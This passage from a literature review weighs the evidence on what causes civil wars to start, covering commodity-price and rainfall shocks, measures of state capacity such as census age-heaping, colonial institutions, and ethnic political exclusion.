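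*psy* > *y*

Income appears on both sides, so it cancels and the condition becomes *ps* > 1. If *p* is 0.2 and *s* is 4, *ps* is 0.8, and fighting is not worthwhile in a poor country or a rich one. Low income makes rebellion more attractive only under further assumptions, for example that the state also has revenue from oil or foreign aid, which does not fall when wages do.

A temporary slump such as a drought, by contrast, cuts this year's earnings but hardly changes the value of controlling the state for the next twenty years. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel developed a formal model of this idea, which predicts that armed conflict will follow economic shocks. Researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in income that the conflict itself could not have caused.

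### Rainfall

Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) used rainfall to test whether low economic growth causes conflict in sub-Saharan Africa, with data from 1981 to 1999. Comparing growth directly with conflict would be misleading, because investors hold back when they expect a war, which can lower growth before the war starts. War does not affect rainfall, so they estimated how much growth varied with rainfall and tested whether that part of growth predicted conflict. They found that lower growth made both civil wars and smaller conflicts more likely.

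Brückner and Ciccone (2007), in *Growth, Democracy, and Civil War*, repeated the analysis for the same years with an updated version of the same conflict data. The original study had found that more rain in the previous year reduced conflict, and the effect was significant at the 5 percent level. With the updated data, it was not significant even at the 10 percent level. It was significant at the 10 percent level when they added the years up to 2003, but not when they also controlled for events that affected the whole region in a given year. For wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, rainfall had no significant effect in either period.

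Rain still had a clear effect on income, but the link between rain and conflict was weak. The control for regional events may be too strict, since neighboring countries often have droughts at the same time and the control would remove some of the droughts' effect. Rain might also affect fighting in ways unrelated to income, such as by washing out roads or spreading malaria. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti found no sign that rain reduced the usable road network.

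Brückner and Ciccone then found that civil war became more likely when the world prices of a country's exports grew more slowly, though smaller conflicts did not. The effect appeared only in countries that were not democracies, where a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the likelihood of war by around 6 percent. If cheap recruits were the whole explanation, lost income should make war more likely under any kind of government.

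### Coffee, oil and the start of wars

Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) compared Colombian municipalities that produced different goods as world prices changed. Violence fell in coffee areas when coffee prices rose, but it increased in oil areas when oil prices rose. Coffee takes a lot of labor to produce, so a higher price means more work and better pay. Oil employs few people, so a higher price gives armed groups more to fight over without raising wages much.

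This fits the cheap-recruit theory well. The municipalities share a national government and army, so a change in national revenue cannot easily explain why coffee and oil had opposite effects. But Colombia was already at war, so the study shows how wages affect the intensity of a conflict, not whether they affect the chance of one starting.

Bazzi and Blattman examined both questions across developing countries in a 2014 paper and concluded that even large price shocks in high-risk countries did not lead to new conflicts. They also argued that earlier findings, including those in a 2010 article by Brückner and Ciccone, depended on the choice of sample and conflict data. They found some evidence that wars already under way became less deadly when export prices rose, but called this result fragile. They added that it might have nothing to do with wages, because higher prices also give governments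 more revenue to suppress rebels or bargain with them.

*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) uses the same data, which cover 118 countries from 1957 to 2007, but reaches a different conclusion. The disagreement is about how to weight the goods in each country's export price index. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights as the country's exports changed, while Ciccone kept them fixed.

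For example, a country might export equal values of coffee, priced at 2, and cotton, priced at 1. The index is the average of the logarithms of the prices, weighted by export share, or 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35. If unrest then disrupts the cotton harvest and coffee's share rises to 80 percent, the index becomes 0.8 × ln 2 = 0.55. This looks like a price rise of 23 percent, although neither price has changed. Bazzi and Blattman used shares from two to four years earlier, but this does not fully solve the problem, because political trouble can disrupt an economy years before a war begins.

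With fixed weights, higher farm prices did make civil war less likely to start. A one-standard-deviation increase in the three-year price change lowered the yearly risk by about half a percentage point, or roughly 30 percent (*p* ≈ 0.03). In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, the reduction was about 60 percent. With changing weights, the effects were less than half as large and not statistically significant. Ciccone has the better argument about weights, but the evidence is still modest. Many of his other estimates have *p*-values between 0.05 and 0.10, and there is no significant effect over the full period when the index uses only each country's main farm export.

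Income shocks may affect where fighting breaks out more than whether it does. In *External Shocks, Internal Shots*, Berman and Couttenier (2015) found that conflict was generally more likely in places where incomes fell, especially those open to trade. The same shocks had no significant effect on a country's overall chance of conflict.

### What a change in price can show

An export price shock has an ambiguous effect on conflict because it changes several things at once. When prices rise, wages may rise too, which makes recruits more expensive. The government also collects more revenue and can pay for more soldiers. Both changes should reduce conflict. But the state and the producing regions become more valuable to capture, which should increase it.

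Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, tried to separate these effects by type of good. They screened more than 3,300 records, found 46 studies that used plausibly independent changes in world prices, and could put 37 of them on a common scale. Price changes had no average effect on conflict across all goods, but the effects differed greatly between types of good.

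| A price rise in | Wages | Value of capture | Average change in conflict, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | Rise most | Rises | −0.021 |
| Oil and gas | Change little | Rises | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand, such as river diamonds | Rise | Rises, and rebels can loot them easily | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | Change little | Rises | None detected |

The changes look small, but prices can rise or fall sharply. Blair and colleagues calculate that the 190 percent rise in coffee prices from 1993 to 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent.

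Governments can earn revenue from every type of good, so revenue alone does not explain why farm goods and oil have opposite effects. Higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the crop, and not where small farms employed more labor. Both findings suggest that wages matter. However, the effect for farm goods varies widely. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, the average estimate shrank to −0.009 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.165).

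The newest meta-analysis raises a harder problem for the theory. *Internal conflicts and shocks* (Laville and Mandon, 2025) collected 2,464 estimates from 64 studies of local conflict, including studies of droughts and floods. It found that journals were less likely to publish results that contradicted researchers' expectations, whereas Blair and colleagues had found no sign of publication bias in their own sample. After correcting for this bias, Laville and Mandon still found that good news for farmers reduced conflict, but bad news for farmers and booms in oil and minerals had no average effect.

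If low wages drive men to rebel, a failed harvest should increase conflict about as reliably as a good price reduces it. In the World Bank's *Do local economic conditions influence the risk of internal conflicts?*, Mandon interprets the less reliable effect of failed harvests as a sign that grievances and state capacity matter too. Another possible explanation is that drought also hurts the rebels, who depend on villages for food.

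The strength of the state may also determine how dangerous a shock is. Leepipatpiboon, Castrovillari and Mineyama (2023), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Conflict*, studied changes in the prices of countries' exports relative to their imports. These shocks led to about twice as much violence in low-income countries as in the average country, and to more violence where governments were short of finance. The wage comparison would predict this, since a fall in wages is most likely to lead a recruit to rebel where he has little to fear from the police.

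### Short slumps and lasting poverty

The price studies make it likely that better-paid farm work reduces fighting, and Ciccone's results extend this to the start of large wars. But this evidence does not show that low wages explain why poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones. A price shock lasts a few years, while the income gap between countries lasts for generations, and lasting poverty reduces the value of the state as well as the wages of recruits. The studies are also poorly suited to testing Fearon and Laitin's reading, because a government can fail to pay its soldiers within months of a price collapse, but roads and rural police posts take decades to build.

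Lasting differences in income are harder to study. *Income and Armed Civil Conflict* uses three new sources of variation in income, unrelated to climate or commodity prices, for up to 179 countries. It finds that the level of income affects the onset of conflict, and that the effect is larger than ordinary regressions estimate. Other researchers argue that the link is spurious. Even if the link is causal, a richer country has both better-paid workers and a better-funded state, so the result is consistent with either explanation, cheap recruits or a weak state.

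Cheap recruits are probably part of the explanation, but the evidence that they are the main part is weak. Holtermann's comparison is the most direct cross-country test of the two explanations, and it favors state weakness. However, it measures state reach by roads, telephones and towns, which are poor indicators of whether a government can police a village or collect taxes there.

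## What happens when state capacity is measured directly?

Better data on policing and taxation would help only if state capacity can explain a war. The political scientist Matthew Kocher argues in *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* (2010) that explanations of war based on state capacity are often circular.

Kocher points out that a capacity is always a capacity to do something in particular. We can ask how well someone solves equations or shoots a basketball, but not how much capacity they have in general. Saying that someone has a high capacity for equations also doesn't explain why they solve them well. An explanation would mention their training or their genes. Kocher compares the mistake to that of a medical student in Molière, who says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

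Kocher's main example is Afghanistan, where some scholars blamed the insurgency of 2006 on the state's low capacity. They presumably meant its capacity to prevent insurgencies, not its capacity to do other things. The claim is then only that an insurgency broke out because the state could not prevent one. Kocher suggests trying the opposite claim, that an insurgency broke out although the state had the capacity to prevent it. This is a contradiction, so the original claim was true by definition.

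Kocher makes the same complaint about Fearon and Laitin, who describe weak states as "financially, organizationally, and politically weak". He also objects to treating income, population and other variables as signs of a single hidden capacity. Almost anything that predicts war could be called such a sign, and then no result would count against the theory.

Defenders of the theory can reply by naming a capacity that researchers can measure before any war, and testing whether it predicts one. Kocher accepts theories of this kind. For example, some scholars of international relations measure a country's power by its tanks, ships and soldiers. They may be wrong about what those forces achieve, but their theory is not circular. Researchers can likewise count the police officers in a district before anyone knows whether a rebellion will start there. Fearon and Laitin's mechanism, in which police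 with local knowledge catch rebels early, is therefore not circular either. The objection is stronger against vague claims about weak states, and it obliges researchers to say which capacity they mean.

Kocher finds at least five meanings of a strong state in the literature.

| Meaning of a strong state | Why it might prevent civil war |
|---|---|
| Centralized, with a connected territory and few powers left to the provinces | Separatists have no provincial government to build on, as they had in the American Civil War and in Yugoslavia |
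| Rich, or able to tax and borrow | The government can pay for its policies |
| Run by professional, salaried officials | Social groups have less reason to fight over public offices |
| Ruled by leaders who face few checks | The government can repress its opponents quickly |
| Equipped with large and capable armed forces and police | Challengers are afraid to start, or lose early |

A state can have some of these qualities without the others. The socialist states of the twentieth century had powerful security forces and few checks on their leaders, but lower incomes than the industrial democracies. Kocher suggests that a large army with unprofessional officers could even make civil war more likely than no army at all.

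### Finding the dimensions

Hendrix (2010), in *Measuring state capacity*, tested whether the different kinds of capacity go together in practice by applying factor analysis to 15 measures that researchers had used. Factor analysis finds measures that rise and fall together across countries and summarizes them with a few scores, called factors. Three factors accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in all 15 measures.

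The main factor, which Hendrix calls rational legality, reflects the quality of the bureaucracy and administration. The others are "rentier-autocraticness", roughly how far a country is an autocracy funded by resource revenue, and "neopatrimoniality", the treatment of public office as private property. Hendrix concludes that surveys of bureaucratic quality and measures of tax capacity are best supported by theory and data, and that researchers should use more than one measure.

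Hanson and Sigman went further and combined 21 indicators into one index, with yearly scores from 1960 to 2015. They treat capacity as a latent variable, which is something nobody observes but which affects many things that we do observe. A teacher does much the same when judging a student's ability from several exams. For each indicator *k*, the model is

*x*ₖ = *c*ₖ + *λ*ₖ*y* + *ε*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the country's score on the indicator in a given year, *y* is its unknown capacity, *c*ₖ is a constant, *λ*ₖ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, and *ε*ₖ is error.

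Suppose two indicators respond equally to capacity. A country scores 0.9 on a rating of its bureaucracy and 0.3 on a tax measure whose typical error is three times as large. The best estimate gives the tax measure one-ninth of the weight, because weights depend on the square of the error, so the country's capacity is about

(9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.84

In the real model, nobody knows the errors or the *λ*s in advance. A computer tries a great many combinations of capacity scores and *λ*s, and spends most of its time on those that fit the data well. This gives a range of plausible scores for every country and year. Missing data widen the range but do not prevent an estimate. The typical country-year has 12 of the 21 indicators.

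Hanson and Sigman expected coercive, extractive and administrative capacity to be closely linked, but also tested whether the three could be distinguished in the data. They ran their model from several starting points, which should all lead to the same answer. The results agreed when the model had one dimension, but usually disagreed when it had two or three, because the indicators move together too closely to divide a country's score between dimensions.

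One reason is that states need information to collect taxes. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combine cross-national statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile and find that a state's information about its society helps it build the capacity to tax. But *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) studies the land register that France began under Napoleon and argues that when politics is unstable, such records may raise revenue only at the local level.

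Head counts of security forces are the exception to this pattern. The number of police officers per person correlates with the index at only 0.03, and the number of soldiers at 0.26, compared with 0.81 for ratings of the bureaucracy. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak or embattled governments hire more police and soldiers in response to trouble, or that training and organization matter more than numbers. Either way, counting police officers is a poor test of Fearon and Laitin's claim about good policing.

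The index has two drawbacks for anyone studying why wars start. First, it includes the share of territory that the government controls and experts' ratings of its monopoly on force. Rebels reduce both, so a low score during a war is partly a result of the war, which is Kocher's circularity again. Somalia, Libya, Syria and Iraq are among the countries whose scores fell most between 1975 and 2015. Using scores from earlier years may not avoid this circularity, because fighting often builds up before it counts as a war. Second, the index has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per head, so about 62 percent of its variation (0.79 squared) goes with income. Only the remaining 38 percent can help separate a weak state from a poor one.

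Hanson and Sigman mainly test whether the index predicts development, and it does. Countries that scored one point higher in 1960 had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010, even after controlling for their income in 1960. This shows that the index measures something other than wealth, but not whether that something prevents war.

*Measures of state capacity* compares seven common measures and finds that they correlate strongly but disagree sharply about some countries, so statistical conclusions can be completely different depending on which one is used. This matters especially for civil war, because onsets are so rare that a few countries can decide the result.

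### What wrong ages reveal

Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang's *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013) measures how much contact people have with the state by how accurately they report their ages to census takers, without using expert ratings. Lee and Zhang call this contact "state presence". In a later article, they use the same measure for legibility, which is how much a state knows about who lives where and does what.

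People who deal with the state often have reasons to know their exact age, because it determines when they can vote, marry, enroll in school or draw a pension. They can work it out from the birth certificates and identity cards the state issues, using the subtraction its schools teach. Where the state is absent, people have little use for an exact age. In Soviet Central Asia in the 1920s, women's exact ages became important only when a new law required proof of age to register a marriage. One Moroccan woman, asked her age for a census, could say only "I am 60 years; 70 I haven't reached".

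People who guess their age tend to choose round numbers. Imagine 1,000 adults, 100 of whom have a true age ending in each digit from 0 to 9. Suppose 600 know their age and the other 400 round to the nearest multiple of five. Someone who is 38 or 42 then says 40, and someone who is 43 or 47 says 45.

| Last digit of reported age | People who know | People who guess | Total | Share of all reports | Gap from 10% |
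|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 200 | 260 | 26% | +16 |
| 5 | 60 | 200 | 260 | 26% | +16 |
| Each of the other eight digits | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6% | −4 |

The Myers index adds up the gaps, ignoring their signs, and divides by two, because every report that one digit gains is one that another digit loses:

(16 + 16 + 8 × 4) / 2 = 32

In this example, 32 percent is also the share of people who gave a wrong age. Of the 400 who guessed, 80 really did have an age ending in 0 or 5 and were right by luck.

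There are usually fewer people at each older age, so in a range such as 20 to 79, slightly more people have ages ending in low digits than in high ones, even if everyone answers correctly. To correct for this, the index repeats the count from ten successive starting ages and pools the results. Switzerland scored 0.15 in 2000 and Sierra Leone 22.07 in 2004, which means that Sierra Leone's census recorded the wrong age for at least 22 percent of people. The true share may be higher, because errors can cancel out if different age groups prefer different digits.

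Some of the errors may come from census takers. In Nepal's hills in 1961, some sat on high ground and asked a local person about the people in the houses they could see. To check whether their measure mostly reflects lazy officials, Lee and Zhang compared it with experts' ratings of how professional a country's bureaucracy is and found no significant correlation. The measure correlates much more strongly with birth registration (−0.72) and literacy (−0.77).

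The measure's link with literacy causes a different problem. A’Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari note that economic historians usually take rounded ages as a sign of poor numeracy, whereas scholars in neighboring fields put more weight on state capacity and culture. If the economic historians are right, accurate ages partly measure schooling, which Collier and Hoeffler used as a proxy for what a recruit gives up by joining a rebellion. Lee and Zhang remove the effect of income, but the measure's correlation with literacy is still −0.64, so much of the problem remains.

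### Do accurate ages predict peace?

Lee and Zhang used the measure to test whether weak states or poor economies explain civil war. They collected 250 censuses from 84 countries and recorded whether an armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths began in the five years after each one. A conflict began after 19 of the censuses, or 7.6 percent. Because these conflicts came after the censuses, they could not have caused the census errors, though earlier conflicts might have.

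They removed from each Myers score the part that income predicts, so that a high score meant a state less present than its income would suggest. With Fearon and Laitin's main control variables included, a score one standard deviation higher raised the probability of a conflict by about five percentage points, or almost two-thirds of the average risk. Income mattered as well. By their estimate, doubling it lowered the probability by

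0.0415 × ln 2 ≈ 0.029

or about three percentage points.

Lee and Zhang conclude that strengthening the state offers greater gains than economic development alone, but their estimates are too close to support a ranking. A one-standard-deviation change in the logarithm of income shifts the risk by 4.8 points, compared with 5.0 for the census measure. The procedure also biases the comparison toward income. If richer countries prevent war because they have more police posts, removing the overlap with income from the census measure attributes that benefit to income. The income estimate therefore can't show that cheap recruits matter, though the estimate for state presence is evidence that something besides income does.

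When Lee and Zhang counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the census measure still predicted onset and income did not. They treat this result cautiously because there were only eight such wars. Rwanda is an exception to the pattern. In 1991 it had one of the best scores in the data for a country of its income, but it was already in a civil war, which had begun the year before with an invasion from Uganda. A state can keep close track of its own villagers and still fail to stop rebels who organize across the border.

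### Force, spending and trust

Fjelde and de Soysa (2009), in *Coercion, Co-optation, or Cooperation*, distinguish three ways in which governments avoid rebellion. They can frighten or defeat opponents (coercion), buy support through public spending (co-optation), or run institutions that people trust enough to obey without much force (cooperation). Using data from 1961 to 2004, they find that trustworthy institutions and high spending on "political goods" (the services people want from a government) predict peace better than coercive capacity does.

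This fits poorly with an argument that starts with police and soldiers, but does not refute it. Coercive capacity is hard to measure, and governments that expect trouble enlarge their armies, which can hide any deterrent effect. Hegre and Sambanis did find that countries with small armed forces were more likely to have civil wars. Trust may also help the police, because a villager who expects officers to protect informers rather than rob them has more reason to denounce a rebel. If so, trustworthy institutions would prevent war partly through the mechanism that Fearon and Laitin describe.

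Fjelde (2009) finds in *Sins of Omission and Commission* that patronage politics, in which rulers reward their supporters with public money and jobs, raises the risk of conflict. Large oil wealth reduces this risk because the government can afford to buy off its opponents as well. Fearon and Laitin, however, found that oil exporters had more civil wars than other countries. Both findings can be true if oil weakens the administration in most countries but gives some rulers enough money to buy off their opponents.

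Fearon later tested broader ratings of government in *Fragilité des États, indicateurs de gouvernance et risque de guerre civile*, using data from the World Bank and the International Country Risk Guide. Countries with worse governance than their income would predict had a higher risk of civil war over the next five to ten years. This provides the prewar measure Kocher asked for and also addresses the overlap with income. However, the ratings are largely expert opinion, and an expert who sees a country becoming unstable may mark down its government years before a war begins.

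### Taxes and reverse causation

Tax revenue as a measure of state capacity does not depend on anyone's opinion, but war can change it quickly. Suppose a government collects 15 percent of national income in taxes for five years, then 10 percent for the next five, after rebels seize two provinces. Its ten-year average is 12.5 percent, compared with 15 percent for a peaceful neighbor whose rate never changed. Comparing the averages would suggest that low taxation leads to war, even though both countries collected the same share until the war began.

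Thies (2010), in *Of rulers, rebels, and revenue*, deals with this by estimating both directions at once. In simplified form, the two equations are

war onset = *a* + *b* × capacity + other causes of war

capacity = *c* + *d* × war onset + other causes of capacity

Thies expected fewer wars to start in stronger states, which would make *b* negative, and expected war to weaken states, which would make *d* negative. Using fiscal measures of capacity, he found that war reduced state capacity, but that capacity had no effect on whether a war started. Primary commodities such as oil and minerals affected capacity directly but not onset.

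Estimating effects in both directions at once is difficult because it requires something that changes a state's revenue without affecting the risk of war in any other way, and few things clearly do. Thies's result could also reflect the limits of taxes as a measure of state capacity. A government can collect duties at a single port without sending anyone into the hills, whereas an income tax requires records of people and what they earn. Hanson and Sigman add that rich countries may tax lightly by choice. Thies's result therefore casts doubt on revenue as a predictor of war onset but is weaker evidence about the role of police and officials in the countryside.

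### Which capacities predict onset?

The evidence is strongest for administrative capacity, especially competent and trustworthy institutions and the state's knowledge of its population. Studies using different data and methods support it, and the effect remains after accounting for income in tests by Lee and Zhang and by Fearon. Hendrix recommends tax capacity as a measure, but it no longer predicts insurgency once researchers account for the damage that war does to revenue. The results for coercive capacity conflict, and the size of an army or police force may be too crude a measure to settle the question.

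National scores also conceal regional differences. A state with good records in the capital and none in the mountains, where rebels would hide, can have the same average as one with mediocre records everywhere. *State Capacity, Insurgency and Civil War* (Koren and Sarbahi, 2017) therefore uses night-time light to estimate how capacity varies within a country.

Even the census result depends on comparisons between countries. It holds when Lee and Zhang compare countries within the same region or decade, but not when they add country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time. That test had little chance of detecting an effect, because the state's presence in its villages changes slowly and the data include only 19 onsets and about three censuses per country. But some older difference between countries, such as how they were colonized, could still have produced both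 the poor records and the wars.

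## Could history or political exclusion explain both poverty and war?

Historical differences between countries may also explain the link between income and war. Djankov and Reynal-Querol (2010) conclude in *Poverty and Civil War* that this link is spurious, because the same historical events shaped countries' incomes and their conflicts.

The link disappears when they add country fixed effects. It also disappears when they compare countries over 1960 to 2000 and control for the death rate among early European settlers and population density in 1500. They report the same for 1825 to 2000, which is long enough for incomes to change a great deal.

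The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that settlers' deaths shaped colonial institutions. Where disease killed many Europeans, few settled, and the colonial powers tended to set up institutions for extracting wealth. Those institutions outlasted colonial rule.

### Bad institutions or a weak state?

In a companion paper, *The Colonial Origins of Civil War*, Djankov and Reynal-Querol (2007) propose that conflict emerges where governments cannot enforce the law and protect property. Between 1960 and 2005, 72 of the 113 former colonies in their sample had a civil war, defined as a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths, compared with 22 of the roughly 100 other countries. All fifteen former colonies with the lowest ratings for law and order had a civil war, compared with four of the fifteen with the highest ratings.

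In an analysis that controls only for population, doubling a country's income in 1960 cuts the odds of a civil war by about 54 percent. A second analysis adds a rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe foreign investors are from expropriation by the government. One more point on this scale cuts the odds by 72 percent, and income no longer has a significant effect.

The ratings date from 1985 to 1995, so many of the wars came before them and may have damaged the institutions. Djankov and Reynal-Querol therefore use only the part of institutional quality that colonial history predicts, since no war after 1960 could have changed which empire ruled a country or how many Europeans lived there in 1900. With this method, moving from the median to the 75th percentile of institutional quality lowers the probability of civil war by 38 percentage points, compared with 15 points in an ordinary regression for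 the former colonies.

The larger figure is valid only if colonial history affects war solely through institutions. One obvious exception is France's readiness to send troops to support friendly rulers in its former African colonies. This would probably lead the estimate to understate the importance of institutions, because former French colonies tended to protect property less well but had fewer wars. Other exceptions could lead it to overstate their importance.

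Djankov and Reynal-Querol present their results as evidence against poverty as a cause of war. The results are much weaker evidence against Fearon and Laitin's argument, which treats income as a proxy for the state's police, administration and reach. If colonial history determined how strong these became, then controlling for it also controls for much of state capacity, leaving little for income to capture. Country fixed effects likewise remove any part of state capacity that never changes. If Fearon and Laitin are right, the effect of income should shrink in both tests. The result is harder to reconcile with the cheap-recruit theory, in which low wages make rebellion attractive whatever historical causes lie behind them.

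An institutional cause therefore mostly restates the state-capacity argument, though how closely depends on how institutions are measured. Safety from expropriation reflects a ruler's restraint as well as the state's strength. Iraq has the lowest score on this measure of any former colony, 1.63 out of 10, yet Saddam Hussein ran a large and feared security service in those years. The law and order rating, which covers the strength and impartiality of the legal system and whether people obey the law, is closer to what Fearon and Laitin had in mind, and income also loses its effect when this rating is used. With a measure of how efficiently courts collect overdue debts, income keeps its effect in the ordinary regression and loses it only in the regression that uses colonial history to predict institutions.

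Fearon's own test, in *Governance and Civil War Onset* (Fearon 2012), has better timing because its governance ratings came before the wars they predicted. The paper supports the view that poor countries face more violence because of poor governance and weak institutions.

### What does the peace of rich countries show?

A separate objection to the fixed-effects result comes from *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* (Brückner 2011), a United Nations University (UNU-WIDER) working paper. Brückner repeats the test with Fearon and Laitin's data and finds that, with country and year fixed effects, neither income nor population has a significant effect on whether a war starts. Income does predict whether a war is in progress, but only until Brückner accounts for whether the country was already at war the year before.

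Brückner nevertheless argues that models with fixed effects are likely to miss an effect of income on war. Many rich Western countries had no civil war between 1945 and 1999, and these models discard that information. Suppose that doubling income cuts the yearly risk of war by one percentage point in 50 poor countries but has almost no effect in 50 rich ones, where the risk is already close to zero. A model that assumes one effect for all 100 countries will find about half a point, which may be too small to distinguish from zero. When Brückner allows the effect to differ by region, higher income goes with less war in sub-Saharan Africa, even with fixed effects.

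This shows that fixed effects are a weak test, but it does not establish that income prevents war. The evidence that rich countries are peaceful comes from comparing countries, which is the kind of evidence Djankov and Reynal-Querol distrust. If Denmark's courts and police made it both rich and peaceful, its peace is evidence for good courts and police rather than for income. Lasting differences between countries may matter a lot, since in Brückner's own figures a model of whether a country is at war explains 17 percent of the variation with ordinary controls and 53 percent with country and year fixed effects. The African result comes from changes in income over time, so it has more to do with harvests and export prices than with the slow growth of a state.

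*Income and Armed Civil Conflict* keeps the comparison between countries and looks for old facts that predict income today but should not affect war in any other way. It uses the speed of mail from London or Washington in 1903, the price of a telegram from Britain in the same year, and the share of people living in towns around 1920. By this method, doubling a country's income lowers the yearly probability of a new conflict by

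0.020 × ln 2 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, when the average is 3.4 percent. An ordinary regression gives 1.0 point. The estimate barely changes with controls for colonial status in 1903 and for conflict in the nineteenth century.

However, fast mail required railways, ports and a working post office at the destination, and Mann lists communication among the techniques that extend a state's reach. Places with fast mail in 1903 may therefore have had stronger administrations as well as richer economies. If so, this evidence shows that the link between poverty and war isn't a coincidence in the data, but it can't separate the effect of income from that of the institutions that Djankov and Reynal-Querol credit.

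### Old states and weak monopolies

*When Strength Becomes Weakness* (Sakstrup 2023) finds that, among 109 countries outside Europe, those that had more developed states between 3500 BCE and 1500 CE tend to have a weaker state monopoly on violence today and to have had more armed conflict from 1946 to 2018. The predicted share of years in conflict is four times as high in countries with highly developed early states as in those that had no institutions above the village or tribe. If good institutions last for centuries, the countries with the oldest states might instead be expected to have the least war.

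Sakstrup argues that European colonizers found strong states hard to defeat and replace, so they often left local rulers in place and built their own administration alongside them. Britain governed much of India indirectly through its princely states. In Burma, the British destroyed the main kingdom, but older authorities survived in the highlands. Italy took Eritrea, while most of Ethiopia kept its own state. Each of these territories ended up with more than one system of authority, which gave later rebels places beyond central control. Governments also created new reasons to fight when they tried to abolish the rival authorities, particularly around independence.

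This may help explain why Asia had so many civil wars even though its dense populations should have made it easier to govern than Africa. It also supports Fearon and Laitin's emphasis on control of the territory, since a capable administration keeps order for whoever runs it and can organize a rebellion if someone other than the government is in charge of it.

The link between early states and modern conflict is better supported than the explanations for it. Sakstrup tested seven possible explanations. A weak monopoly on violence and a large population accounted for the most, and wealth for less, but Sakstrup calls the test a cautious probe because the estimates are very uncertain. War can also lower a country's rating for its monopoly on violence, so a low rating may be a result of war rather than a cause. Hanson and Sigman's index has the same problem.

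Studies of Africa disagree about the pattern itself. As Sakstrup notes, Wig found in 2016 that African ethnic groups with centralized states before colonization were less likely to fight the government after independence, perhaps because they could bargain with it more effectively. Wilfahrt's *A Precolonial Paradox?* uses new data on nineteenth-century African states to explain the disagreement. It finds that early statehood increased civil conflict only where political power had been highly concentrated, and that conflict was less common where authority had been more diverse.

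### Who is shut out of power?

Ethnic exclusion is the other main rival explanation. Fearon and Laitin found that neither ethnic diversity nor their measures of discrimination predicted civil war. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) reply in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* that such measures describe a country's population or its general policies, but not who controls the government.

An example shows what a diversity score misses. Take two countries in which 80 percent of people belong to one ethnic group and 20 percent to another. The probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups is the same in both:

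1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32

The two groups share the cabinet in one country, while in the other the small group holds every post and shuts out four-fifths of the population. The score is also nearly constant over time, whereas a group can lose power suddenly, as groups in Chad, Afghanistan and Liberia have done. An older data set, Minorities at Risk, followed individual groups but mostly left out those in power, so researchers had few groups to compare with the excluded ones. Studies that used it reached conflicting results about political discrimination.

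Cederman and colleagues built a data set, Ethnic Power Relations, covering 155 countries from 1946 to 2005, with the help of nearly 100 experts. It includes an ethnic group if an organization claims to represent the group in national politics or if the state discriminates against its members politically. Experts judged how much executive power each group's representatives held, including the presidency, the cabinet and senior army posts. The next table shows how often a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths began in a group's name.

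| Group's position | Years observed | Conflicts begun | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional power only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| No power, but no active discrimination | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Self-declared independence from the center | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

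Cederman and colleagues report a rate of 0.66 percent for excluded groups and 0.23 percent for groups in power. This comparison overstates the raw difference because the groups in power include those that rule more or less alone, which by definition cannot rebel. Without them, the rate for groups in power is 0.33 percent. The groups that declared independence are also a doubtful case because all of them were involved in violence at some point. Leaving them out lowers the rate for excluded groups to 0.57 percent.

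The difference is larger still in a regression that omits the groups ruling alone and controls for group size, past conflict, national income and population. In that regression, exclusion multiplies the odds of a rebellion by about 3.4. Groups that had lost power within the previous two years were at even greater risk, and larger groups were more likely to rebel. The results hold for the 76 conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

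Exclusion does not explain away the link between income and war. In the same regression, doubling national income lowers the odds of rebellion by about 22 percent. With country fixed effects, only exclusion still has an effect. But this comparison favors exclusion, because a country usually has both excluded and included groups that the model can compare in the same year, while national income is the same for all of them.

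The causal direction is also open to question. A government may exclude a group because it expects a rebellion. The experts recorded each group's position before the fighting began, but a government may already have purged the group by then in anticipation of war. Cederman and colleagues take the distribution of power as given, but they suggest that ethnic elites can capture the state more easily where the state and civil society are weak. Exclusion would then be partly a consequence of state weakness.

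Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) used the idea to compare whole countries. States that excluded large parts of their population on ethnic grounds were more likely to face armed rebellion, but highly diverse societies were not more prone to conflict. States with a short history of direct rule had more secessionist conflicts, a finding that concerns the state's reach as much as ethnicity.

These findings changed the minds of some influential scholars. One was Stathis Kalyvas, whose research on Algeria and Greece supplied part of Fearon and Laitin's account of informers. He endorsed a later book, *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* by Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug, as robust evidence "that grievances do matter after all".

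But Fearon and Laitin's point that grievances are too common to predict particular wars largely holds. Even a group that faces active discrimination has only about a 9 percent chance of rebelling within ten years. The data also cover only ethnic conflicts, so they cannot explain a communist insurgency that recruits across ethnic lines. And some of the conflicts have little to do with the countryside. In Togo in 1991, President Eyadéma had to accept power sharing, and later that year he and his allies in the army launched a coup that better rural policing would not have prevented.

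### When does a dispute turn violent?

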